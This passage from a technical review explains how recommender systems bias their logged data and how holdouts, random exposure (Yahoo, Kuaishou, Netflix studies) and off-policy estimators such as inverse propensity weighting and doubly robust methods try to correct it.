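- Films in the exposure-only set could appear in the surveys but not among the top picks. A survey showed a film's title and poster, and asked what rating the user would expect to give it and how certain they were.
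- Films in the control set appeared in neither place.

Because the three films in a group were about equally promising for that person, differences in how often people watched them show the effect of the treatment. In groups where the user had seen at least one film through the experiment, people watched 1.2% of control films, 1.4% of exposure-only films and 3.2% of recommended films over six months. A looser measure, which counts any new rating as a viewing, gives 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. The effect of exposure alone depends heavily on the measure, but recommendation adds more than a percentage point to it on both.

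The surveys suggest why. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and less likely to watch films they were unsure about. The chance of watching was about 3 percentage points lower at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest. Recommendations did not reduce uncertainty on average, but they did for films a person had been very unsure about, and they moved expectations for those films toward the site's prediction. They also increased the chance of opening a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while exposure alone had no such effect. The 2026 version of the paper concludes that information matters more than exposure, especially for less experienced consumers.

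This makes it harder to treat a holdout group's choices as a record of what people want. Held-out users who skip a film may dislike the idea of it or may not know what it is. Their clicks are free of the recommender's influence, but may also be less informed than those of people who saw recommendations. Ratings that people give after watching are less affected by this problem. A company could also give held-out users neutral information, such as a synopsis and a trailer for every film, though someone would still have to decide which films appear first.

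The MovieLens results can't show how a person with no history of recommendations would choose, because participants had each rated more than 100 films and kept using the recommender throughout. A person who watched a recommended film also had less time for one from the control set, which could exaggerate the difference between the sets.

### Hold-backs at Netflix

Companies often use hold-backs because users lose little from them. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, analyzed a hold-back with 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. Everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it, including changes to the models' design, the training data and the weight given to actions such as a thumbs-up.

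Subscribers with the updated system watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles than the control group. The updates also moved recommendations away from the biggest hits (the top 5% of titles by plays). Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half of the catalogue hardly changed. An index of concentration on a few titles fell by 1.2% for plays and 5.7% for recommendations.

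People finished more titles and gave more positive ratings in total. The average title was about as well matched as before or slightly worse. The share of plays that lasted 30 minutes and the share that earned a thumbs-up both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better system led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these titles lowered the average match quality.

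The experiment precisely measures the effect of two months of engineering changes. It does not show what subscribers would have watched without a recommender, because the control group still had a homepage personalized from years of viewing. The control group's data is therefore contaminated by the older version of the recommender. If both versions promote a certain kind of show equally, comparing them will not reveal that influence.

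The small effects also don't show how much harm a true holdout would do. A separate Netflix demand model estimates that going back to a ten-year-old algorithm would reduce the number of days on which people play something by 4%, about 20 times the 0.21% difference in this experiment. Even a hold-back becomes harder to sustain over time. According to Spotify's glossary, people in the group miss improvements, and their product can drift so far from the current one that the comparison loses its value. Spotify's solution is to release everyone and start a new group, which works for measuring recent progress but would defeat the purpose of a group meant to stay unexposed.

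What the older system learns during a hold-back can also matter a great deal, as an experiment on a short-video platform shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. For a week, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

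Luo and colleagues argue that viewers' responses revealed a demand for celebrity content that the recommender had underestimated, so it served them more. The effect outlasted the campaign because the system's estimates had changed, even if the viewers' tastes had not. If a company turns off someone's recommendations and later uses their old profile, this part of the influence will return immediately. Similarly, if the older model used for a hold-back group keeps learning from everyone's viewing, the new system will affect that group's recommendations through the shared data. Keeping the groups separate would require separating their training data as well as what they are shown.

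### Spillover and whole communities

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but it does not stop them from influencing each other. In the Twitter experiment, people with chronological timelines followed people with ranked ones and saw what they reposted. Huszár and colleagues accept that this violates the standard assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. They expect that it made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking.

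The consequences are different for a company that wants training data. Suppose that 10% of people would watch a series if nobody had a recommender, and 30% would watch it if they had one. Some held-out people hear about the series from friends, so 16% of the held-out group watches it. The measured effect is then 14 percentage points instead of 20. A model trained on the held-out group would estimate demand at 16% instead of 10%, which is 60% too high.

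Companies could reduce this by assigning whole communities, such as schools, towns or clusters of accounts that mostly follow one another. The statistical price depends on how similar people in a community are. With communities of $m$ people, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $\rho$ is the correlation between the responses of two people in the same community. If a company holds out 1 million people in communities of 1,000 and the correlation is only 0.01, they provide as much information about average demand as about 91,000 people selected individually. With a correlation of 0.05, the figure falls to about 20,000. The quality of the service would also depend on where people live or whom they know, as in Chislett and colleagues' case of whole hospitals.

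Communities on a large network also see content from outside. A town's residents might mostly follow one another and still see posts from national politicians and celebrities who owe much of their popularity to ranking elsewhere. The method suits services that people use mainly within small groups, such as a school's messaging app, better than a global public feed.

Assigning communities does not remove the system's influence on what gets produced. If studios commission series that do well in recommendations, or people write posts in the style that ranking rewards, a held-out community will choose from a catalogue that already reflects the system. Experimenters could remove this influence only by withholding the system from most of the audience until producers stopped catering to it. The comparison group, which would still have the system, would then be very small and would also choose from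 the changed catalogue.

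## Experiments that randomize what people are shown

An operator that cannot turn off its recommender for any users can still choose some of the items it shows at random. People then respond to items the system would not have picked for them, which directly addresses selective exposure. A company can start doing this at any time, whereas a never-exposed group has to be planned in advance.

### Four ways to add chance

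Suppose a news site has one prominent slot and 20 available articles, and it sets aside 1 million visits for exploration. The simplest method is uniform randomization, in which every article has a 1-in-20 chance of appearing on each visit, so each is shown about 50,000 times. For each visit, the site records who the visitor was, which article appeared and whether the visitor clicked.

Under the epsilon-greedy method, the site usually shows the article with the highest estimated click rate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random from all $K$ articles. The current favorite therefore has a propensity of $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$, and every other article has $\varepsilon/K$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the favorite never changes, it gets about 905,000 of the million showings and the others get about 5,000 each.

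Thompson sampling accounts for how uncertain each estimate is. The system keeps a range of plausible click rates for every article, draws one rate at random from each range, and shows the article with the highest draw. Suppose there are only two articles, and the first has received 20 clicks from 100 showings and the second 1 click from 10. If the system began by treating all click rates as equally likely, the second article has a 32% chance of getting the next showing. If the second article had instead received 10 clicks from 100 showings, its observed click rate would be the same, but its chance would fall to 2.5%.

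For ranked lists, an operator can keep the usual order but flip a coin to decide whether to swap two neighboring items, so each order has a propensity of one-half. The operator records the order shown and the item the person clicked. Items near the top get more clicks because of their position, and the swaps separate this advantage from an item's own appeal. Users barely notice the swaps, but the method compares only items that the ranking had already placed side by side, so it gives no information about an item ranked 4,000th.

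Epsilon-greedy choice and Thompson sampling are adaptive, meaning that earlier responses determine what the system shows next. This limits the burden on users, because the system soon stops showing articles that seem unpopular. But if an article happens to do poorly in its first few showings, the system rarely shows it again, so its average stays too low. If an article happens to do well early, the system shows it many more times, which pulls its average back down. Simple averages from adaptive data therefore tend to be too low, especially for the items people rarely saw.

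### Recording the propensity

Each time an item is shown, the operator has to log its propensity, the probability it had of being shown, because later reweighting uses this to correct for uneven exposure. In Thompson sampling, these probabilities change as responses arrive, and they also differ from person to person if the system uses visitors' characteristics. Nobody can work them out later without a copy of the model as it was when the item was shown.

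If a system always shows its top choice, every other option has a propensity of zero, and recording propensities doesn't help. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) tested several methods for estimating a new ranking's performance from a log with no randomness, and the standard methods failed completely. Outside researchers rarely get suitable data. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) describes datasets with recorded propensities and a known correct answer as scarce, and relies on simulations and the Open Bandit dataset, released in 2021.

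### Yahoo's random front page

In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one news article at a time, from a pool of about 20 that human editors refreshed every hour. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a "random bucket" of visitors for whom the site chose the highlighted article uniformly at random. The bucket produced about 40 million events in ten days. The paper does not give the bucket's share of Yahoo's total traffic.

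The team used the data to test new algorithms without deploying them. Their replay method goes through the log visit by visit and works out which article the new algorithm would have chosen. It keeps a visit and its outcome only if the visitor saw that same article. Because chance alone decided what each visitor saw, the remaining visits show how the algorithm would have performed on live traffic. With 20 articles, only one visit in 20 remains, or about 2 million out of 40 million.

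To check the method, Li and colleagues replayed the choices of a system that served another group of visitors during the same ten days. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, for individual articles and for each day overall. This test wouldn't have worked with an ordinary log, which contains no responses to the articles that a different algorithm would have chosen.

The comparison also required correcting the ordinary log for repeated views. Visitors in the live group saw the same winning article repeatedly, and the team suspected that people become less likely to click each time they see an article again. They therefore counted consecutive views of one article by one person as a single view. Otherwise, the raw click rate would have reflected both an article's appeal and how often the system had repeated it.

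### Random videos on Kuaishou

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger intervention on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. From April 22 to May 8, 2022, each time the system prepared a list of videos for someone in the experiment, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one video, chosen at random, with another drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about the intervention.

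The company keeps the insertion probability secret, but the published data give an idea of the scale. They contain 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 people, who also received about 322 million ordinary recommendations over a month that included the two weeks before the experiment. On average, each person received about 43 random videos and 11,800 ordinary ones. The experiment covered more than 200,000 people, but the researchers dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, so the dataset probably overrepresents heavy users.

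*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used these data to measure the bias in ordinary logs. It compared how the same 12,472 people responded to the same 5,486 videos in both kinds of record. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video when the ordinary recommender chose it and 13.3% when it was inserted at random. A company that used the first figure to measure the videos' general appeal would overestimate that appeal by a factor of 2.5.

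The ordinary log did better at ranking the 38 content categories against one another. Its ranking by share of video watched had a correlation of 0.78 with the random log's, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. For rankings by clicks, the correlation was only 0.44. So whether an ordinary log is good enough depends partly on which preference signal a company uses. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested whether ordinary logs rank recommenders in the same order as much denser user feedback does, and similarly found that the answer varies by dataset.

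The reason people watched so much more of the recommended videos is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 73% of the average gap between categories to different responses to the same videos, and the rest to the two logs containing those videos in different proportions. Good targeting probably explains some of the difference in responses, since the recommender showed each video to people likely to enjoy it. Differences in the time of day, the position in the feed or the viewer's mood could also have contributed, and the data can't separate these effects.

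Even a short period of random insertions can help correct ordinary averages. When Zhang and colleagues measured each category's gap in late April and subtracted it from the ordinary averages for early May, the average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered only one following week and only people who appeared in both logs again.

Public datasets of randomly shown items differ greatly in how much data they have on each item. The table uses the dataset sizes that Gao and colleagues report.

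| Dataset | Items | Random showings or ratings | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo front page, 271-article release | 271 | 45,811,883 | 169,000 |
| Open Bandit, uniform part | 80 | 2,691,861 | 33,600 |
| KuaiRand | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | 156 |
| Yahoo R3, ratings on request | 1,000 | 54,000 | 54 |
| Coat, ratings on request | 300 | 4,640 | 15 |

Open Bandit also contains 24 million records collected by Thompson sampling on the same 80 items, which allows a direct comparison of adaptive and uniform data. The two largest collections lack user IDs, so researchers can't use them to study how one person's choices develop.

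For *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a more recent dataset from Kuaishou, researchers used a questionnaire to ask randomly selected users of the app's live-streaming service how often they wanted the current streamer recommended to them, and collected 25,403 responses. Random selection prevents the company from asking only its most enthusiastic users. But users are asked about a streamer they have already come across, presumably often through a recommendation, so selective exposure remains.

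### How much randomness users accept

*Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) studied the downside for users of random recommendations. According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, more than 600 people looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service with five recommendation slots. The researchers filled between zero and five of these slots with random films.

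With one or two random films, people did not rate the recommendations significantly lower for relevance, helpfulness or transparency, and they used them about as much as before. With more than two, ratings and use both dropped sharply. The drop in use also limits data collection, because people who ignore a panel of recommendations provide few responses to learn from.

The study suggests that a company should mix random items in with good ones instead of giving some people an entirely random list. It doesn't show that two random slots in five are harmless on a real service, because each participant chose only one film. An effect too small to detect in one session could still matter to someone who sees such a list every evening.

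### Benefits that ordinary tests miss

Exploration can also help users, because a recommender that never shows new items gathers no data on which of them people like. An ordinary A/B test measures this benefit poorly. Suppose half of a platform's users see some experimental items and half do not. Only the first group sees the items that fail, but once the system identifies a good item, it recommends it to both groups. The difference between the groups then includes the harm from the failures but misses most of the benefit, so exploration can seem useless or harmful even when it improves the service for everyone.

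One solution is to divide the catalogue as well as the users, so that each group benefits only from its own discoveries, but this changes the service that the test is supposed to measure. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month trial on a platform where people view posts called stories, in which the groups differed only in how much of the catalogue they could see. Compared with a reference group that could see 70% of creators, people with a smaller catalogue viewed 1.2% fewer new or little-known stories and finished 19.0% fewer of them. They watched slightly more established content instead. A recommender with fewer candidates is less likely to have a new story that suits a given person, so small tests of this kind could underestimate what exploration would achieve with the full catalogue.

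In *PinEqualizer* (2026), Pinterest's engineers make the related criticism that a divided test covering a small percentage of the catalogue can't accurately measure how users would respond to all of it. Their alternative is a long-running experiment that removes fresh content for one group and an equal amount of randomly chosen content for the other. This separates the value of freshness from the effect of having less to see. They found that gains in long-term retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration.

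Members of the first group, which Pinterest calls a holdout, still use the recommender, as do members of Netflix's hold-back. The result gives platforms a reason to explore, but it provides little evidence of how accurately the resulting data reflect what people want.

### Cheap in total, thin per title

A rough calculation for a streaming service illustrates the trade-off. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate by simulation that fully random recommendations would reduce engagement at Netflix by 16%. If losses are proportional, randomizing 1% of traffic costs

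$$0.01 \times 16\% = 0.16\%$$

of total engagement. The true figure could be lower if the service scatters random titles among good ones, since people can ignore them. It could be higher if a small group gets nothing but random titles for months and some of its members cancel their subscriptions.

Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, so 1 million random showings give each one about 143. If people play a title 2% of the time when they see it, the standard error of its estimated play rate is

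$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{143}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The service would expect about three plays per title, and could easily see one or five by chance. It could not reliably distinguish a title with a 2% play rate from one with 4%.

| Random showings | Per title | Expected plays per title | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 143 | 3 | 1.2 |
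| 10 million | 1,429 | 29 | 0.37 |
| 100 million | 14,286 | 286 | 0.12 |

Personal preferences are even harder to measure. If the service divides its subscribers into ten groups with different tastes, 1 million showings provide only about 14 per title in each group. Broad questions need far less data. Grouping the same titles into 38 equal categories would give about 26,000 showings per category and a standard error below 0.1 percentage points, provided the aim is only to describe the titles in that catalogue. For the same reason, KuaiRand's 156 showings per video are enough to compare categories but not to judge most individual videos.

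An operator can learn more from each showing by favoring items it expects people to like. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) used a simulation with 10,000 items to estimate how well a recommender would perform if it chose among the ten best items for each person. Estimates from 1,000 observations in a personalized log, which contained only the ten items with the highest rough estimates, were as accurate as those from 100,000 observations in a uniform log. The uniform log needed more observations because only one in 1,000 of its showings was of an item the recommender would choose.

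This efficiency makes it harder to learn what people would like outside the system's current picks. The personalized log has no responses to the other 9,990 items, and the system chose the ten it contains using its estimates. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform randomization gives the best protection against large errors when an operator knows neither which recommender it will want to evaluate nor how people will respond. They also describe compromises in which promising items appear more often but every item has some chance of being shown. For learning preferences, such a compromise is safer than a log of the top ten, provided the less promising items still appear often enough to yield usable estimates.

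### Influence that random showings do not remove

Randomization removes selective exposure only within the pool an operator draws from. Yahoo's editors chose the 20 or so articles, and the Kuaishou pool had only 7,583 videos, compared with the 32 million in the users' ordinary records. Even if an operator drew from the whole catalogue, the recommender would still influence what gets produced.

Randomizing what people are shown can also leave immediate influence in place. A random film under a heading such as "top picks for you" still looks like a recommendation, with the added pull found in the MovieLens experiment. Labeling the film as random would remove this false endorsement, but people might then ignore it. Neighboring items can also affect how people respond. A random video on Kuaishou appeared in a feed of videos selected for that person, so a viewer might have skipped it because something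 better was likely to come next.

The main limitation of randomization is that it doesn't undo lasting changes in people's preferences. Someone who came to like baking videos through a year of recommendations may well pick another one from a random list, and more random showings would only measure that acquired taste more precisely.

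## Correcting logged data for what the system chose to show

Operators usually have far more ordinary log data than random data. They can sometimes use the ordinary log to estimate how people would have responded to a different policy, or rule for choosing what to show. Engineers call this counterfactual or off-policy evaluation. It requires that the logging policy, the rule in use when the data were recorded, involved some chance. The basic method, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to responses to options that the system rarely showed.

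### How the weighting works

Suppose a log contains $n$ showings. For showing $i$, $x_i$ is what the system knew about the person and the occasion, $a_i$ is the option it showed, and $r_i$ is the response (1 for a click and 0 for no click). The propensity is $\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$, and $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a new policy would show the same option. The estimated average response to the new policy is

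$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

If the new policy would show an option three times as often as the logging policy did, each response to that option counts three times. The estimate is right on average because the propensity cancels out. For a person with characteristics $x$, the expected value of one term is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,E[r \mid x,a] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,E[r \mid x,a]$$

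and the right-hand side is the average response under the new policy. This result needs four assumptions:

- The logging policy had some chance of showing every option that the new policy might show.
- The propensities are correct.
- Nothing missing from $x$ influenced both what people saw and how they responded.
- People would respond to a given option in the same way under either policy, which rules out changing tastes and effects of one showing on the next.

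In the earlier example, the system showed comedies with a propensity of 0.9 and documentaries with a propensity of 0.1. The first log had 180 comedy clicks and 30 documentary clicks from 1,000 showings. Dividing each count by its propensity gives an estimate of 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 clicks per 1,000 showings for a policy that always shows comedies, and 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 for one that always shows documentaries. These estimates match the true click rates of 20% and 30%.

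Weighting also works when the system targets particular people, provided the propensities are specific to each person. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 showings went to people the system had classified as documentary fans, who had a 40% chance of seeing a documentary and clicked on 35% of those they saw. The other 800 showings went to people with a 2.5% chance of seeing one, who clicked on 10%. The log again contains 100 documentary showings and 30 clicks, 28 of them from fans. The weighted estimate is now 28 ÷ 0.4 + 2 ÷ 0.025 = 150 clicks per 1,000 showings. The click rate across everyone is 15%, half the 30% obtained by dividing clicks by documentary showings.

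The log from months later, when tastes had reversed, contained 270 comedy clicks and 20 documentary clicks. Reweighting gives 270 ÷ 0.9 = 300 and 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200, or 30% for comedies and 20% for documentaries. Like simple division, reweighting recovers the changed tastes, because it corrects for how often each option appeared but does not alter the responses. Inverse propensity weighting can therefore correct for selective exposure, but not for immediate influence, lasting change or spillover.

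### The cost in precision

For a policy that always shows documentaries, each documentary in the original log has a weight of 10 and each comedy a weight of 0. A showing adds 10 to the total with a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and otherwise adds nothing. The variance per showing is

$$10^2 \times 0.03 - 0.3^2 = 2.91$$

If the operator tested the policy directly by showing only documentaries, the variance would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The log must therefore be about 14 times as large as a direct test to be equally precise. With 1,000 showings, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for the direct test and 5.4 for the log, which is too large to show reliably that documentaries do better than comedies. If the documentaries' propensity were 0.01, the log would have to be about 140 times as large.

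Ranked lists make the problem much worse because each possible list is a separate option. There are 1,860,480 ways to fill five ordered slots from 20 items, so the propensity of any one list can be tiny.

### Clipping, self-normalization and doubly robust estimates

Clipping sets a maximum weight. With a maximum of 5, each documentary click counts as 5 instead of 10, so the variance falls to 0.73 but the estimated click rate falls from 30% to 15%. Because clicks can't be negative, clipping can only lower an estimate. It lowers estimates most for policies that favor options the old system rarely showed. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) examined this trade-off in a production test at the advertising company Criteo, where engineers usually want to detect improvements of about 1%. The researchers needed a maximum weight below 100 to keep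 the variance acceptable, but one above $10^{23}$ to guarantee an acceptably small bias.

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of showings. In the example, it gives 30 clicks out of 100 documentary showings. The result no longer depends on how many documentaries happened to appear in the log, and the variance falls to about 2.1. Self-normalized estimates are generally slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

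Engineers often combine clipping with normalization, which assumes that the clipped responses resemble the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. Registered customers make up 10% of a store's visitors. A new policy raises their average value from 10 to 12, while other visitors stay at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But if clipping removes 30% of the registered customers' weight and none of the others', the normalized estimate is 1.8, and the policy appears to have lowered the average. Normalizing separately within groups of similar visitors reduces this error.

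A doubly robust estimate starts with a model $\hat q$ that predicts the response to every option, and uses the weighted log to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\hat q(x_i,\pi)$ is the average predicted response to what the new policy would show. The estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is correct. If the propensities are correct, a poor model only makes the estimate less precise. Even a perfect model has limited value when individual responses are hard to predict. In the example, a model with the true click rates still leaves a variance of 2.1, because it can't predict which showings will lead to a click. Gilotte and colleagues found little to gain from response models in display advertising, where only about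 one showing in 1,000 produces a click.

| Method | Average estimate for documentaries | Variance per showing | Data needed, relative to a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 30% | 0.21 | 1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 30% | 2.91 | 14 |
| Clipping at 5 | 15% | 0.73 | More data can't remove the bias |
| Self-normalization, large log | 30% | 2.1 | 10 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 30% | 2.1 | 10 |

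### Options that never appeared

None of these methods can recover responses to an option that the system never showed. Suppose the service also has filmed operas but never shows them, so their propensity is zero. The weighted estimate for a policy that always shows operas is zero clicks, even if many people would love them. The self-normalized estimate is zero divided by zero. The doubly robust estimate is whatever the model predicts from people's responses to other genres.

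Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, studied how much missing responses can mislead an unweighted evaluation. They simulated people whose complete preferences they knew, let an evaluator see only the items those people had consumed, and compared a perfect recommender with a list of the most popular items. In the version they considered most realistic, matched to purchases on the video game store Steam, the perfect recommender won every time on precision, the share of recommended items that counted as relevant. But it won only 5% of the time on recall, the share of relevant items it found, and never on how high the first relevant item appeared. In one version matched to MovieLens ratings, the perfect recommender never won on any measure, while in most of the others it won at least 86% of the time on every measure. The size of the problem depends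 on assumptions about how people find and choose items. Tian and Ekstrand point out that counterfactual methods can't fix the problem for items a person never encountered.

Reweighting can sometimes work even when the ranking is fixed, because people differ in how far they scroll. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) replaces the probability that the system picks each item with the probability that a person views each position. If 20% of people reach position 10 and 80% reach position 2, a response to a video at position 10 gets a weight of 4 when the new ranking would move that video to position 2. This method works only if a video's appeal doesn't depend on its position or its neighbors, and it can't help with videos that never made the list.

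### Unknown propensities and hidden causes

If an operator drew each option at random and recorded the probabilities, people's hidden traits don't bias the estimate, because the selection depended only on chance and the information the system had. Hidden traits can bias the estimate when analysts have to estimate the probabilities afterwards, or when people found items themselves through search or a friend.

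Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) show in *Recommendations as Treatments* that the bias from misestimated propensities depends on the ratio of true to estimated propensity. If the true propensity is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, responses to that option count twice as much as they should. An error of the same size hardly matters for an option with a propensity of 0.9. They therefore suggest that overestimating small propensities may be better, because it reduces variance, though it adds some bias.

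A hidden cause can bias the estimate even in a very large log. In the example with documentary fans, suppose the log omitted the system's classification. An analyst would see only that 10% of showings were documentaries, use a propensity of 0.1 for everyone, and estimate a click rate of 30% instead of 15%. More data would only make the wrong figure look more certain. Schnabel and colleagues mention a friend's recommendation as another cause that might not be recorded. Their regression method for estimating propensities assumes that the recorded information is sufficient, which an analyst can't confirm from the log alone.

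### Tests on randomly chosen items

Schnabel and colleagues first tested reweighting on film ratings for which they had filled in all the missing values, so they knew the true errors. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, favoring high ones, as real users tend to do. One set of predictions gave five stars to many one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The uncorrected estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better, because few one-star ratings had been revealed. Reweighting by the known probability that each rating would be revealed gave the true errors to three decimal places.

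They then trained models on two real datasets and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. In the Yahoo music data, 15,400 people gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs. Reweighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In the Coat data, 290 online workers rated 24 coats they had looked at in a simulated shop and 16 random ones. The error for this dataset fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

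For Coat, the researchers estimated propensities from traits such as the shopper's age group and the coat's color. For Yahoo, they estimated them partly from 5% of the random ratings, which showed how common each star rating was among songs people hadn't chosen. The large improvement on Yahoo therefore doesn't show that an operator can do without random data, although a small amount may be enough.

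Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson’s Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, obtained less encouraging results with cruder propensities. They estimated each item's propensity from its popularity alone, using the same value for every user. They then ranked 104 versions of recommendation models with several evaluation methods and compared each ranking with the one based on random items. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.622 without correction and 0.644 with reweighting on the Yahoo data, and 0.202 and 0.225 respectively on Coat. Neither difference was statistically significant.

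They say this happens because a few heavily promoted items can dominate an evaluation. In a MovieLens test with 200,018 ratings of 3,449 films, one model scored 0.373 and another 0.369 on a measure of ranking quality. When the researchers excluded four very popular films, which had about 1% of the ratings, the second model led 0.350 to 0.339. On those four films alone, the first model led 0.695 to 0.418.

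Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, the statistical pattern in which a trend found within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In the textbook version, every group shows the same trend. The MovieLens case is weaker because the first model did better on the four films. MovieLens also had no random ratings to show which model was better overall. Yahoo did have random ratings, and a similar reversal there favored the model that did better on the less popular songs.

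Their remedy is to evaluate models separately on popular and less popular items, then average the results, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. This raised agreement with the random data to 0.710 on Yahoo and 0.283 on Coat. Simply leaving out the five most popular items gave higher agreement, 0.722 on Yahoo and 0.509 on Coat. When propensities are rough guesses, a simple adjustment for popularity may therefore be safer than weighting each response individually.

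### Tests against live experiments

Gilotte and colleagues checked the method more directly using 39 past A/B tests at Criteo, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they estimated the new system's effect on clicks using only data from the old system and compared the estimate with the live result. The old system chose its lists partly at random and recorded their probabilities, so the propensities were known.

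| Estimate | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed | Predicted improvements that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 64% | 28% |
| Clipped and normalized | 0.24 | 33% | 47% |
| Normalized within groups | 0.36 | 28% | 53% |
| Normalized for each situation | 0.49 | 16% | 56% |

The researchers left out unclipped estimates because the margins of error were too wide to support any decision. Clipping alone underestimated new systems so consistently that it missed most of the improvements. The best method missed far fewer, but 44% of the improvements it predicted did not appear in the live test. The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 39 tests. Their margins are ±0.35 for the first and ±0.13 for the last. An operator could reasonably use such estimates to decide which systems to test live, but not to replace the live tests.

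The short-video study that weighted responses by position used a one-week live test with more than 40 million users. For the new ranking in the main feed, the correlation between daily estimates and daily live results was 0.91 for explicit signals such as likes, but only 0.17 for implicit ones such as watching to the end. In a second feed of similar videos, it was 0.49 for explicit signals and 0.88 for implicit ones. Each correlation is based on at most seven days and measures how well the estimates followed daily changes, which is easier than predicting whether a new ranking will beat the old one. A common variant of the measure, which rescales each person's score so that an ideal ranking gets 1, correlated negatively with live results in every comparison.

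Recent work also uses reweighting to improve live tests instead of replacing them. Two versions of a recommender would often show a person the same item, so one response can provide evidence about both. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports substantially smaller errors when the two versions are similar. When they have no useful overlap, the method is the same as an ordinary comparison of averages.

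*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) compares each of the two versions being tested with a hypothetical version between them. Because each comparison uses shared data, errors in the two estimates tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. On real data, the method picked the wrong version no more often than existing methods while using half as much test data.

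### Long-term effects and changing users

Clicks today can be poor predictors of what people will do later. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites evidence that frequent health reminders may increase physical activity at first but reduce it over time or lead people to drop out. An operator could reweight long-term outcomes directly, but these are noisy, so the estimates have high variance. The usual alternative is to predict the long-term outcome from short-term signals, which works only if those signals capture the policy's entire long-term effect.

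*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. It weights each record by how much more likely the record's short-term signals, such as clicks and likes, would be under the new policy than under the old one. Many different songs lead to the same signals, so these weights vary less than weights for individual songs. A separate model estimates the part of the long-term effect that the signals miss.

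The team, which included Spotify researchers, tested the method on a music streaming service in May 2023. About 4 million users received one of three recommendation policies for three weeks. The team used older logs and early results to predict how much people would stream in the third week. The table gives the mean squared errors in thousandths.

| Method | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
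| Inverse propensity weighting | 8.47 | 9.74 | 6.61 |
| Short-term signals only | 8.32 | 9.57 | 6.48 |
| Doubly robust | 8.05 | 9.41 | 6.34 |
| Combined method | 7.00 | 8.62 | 5.72 |

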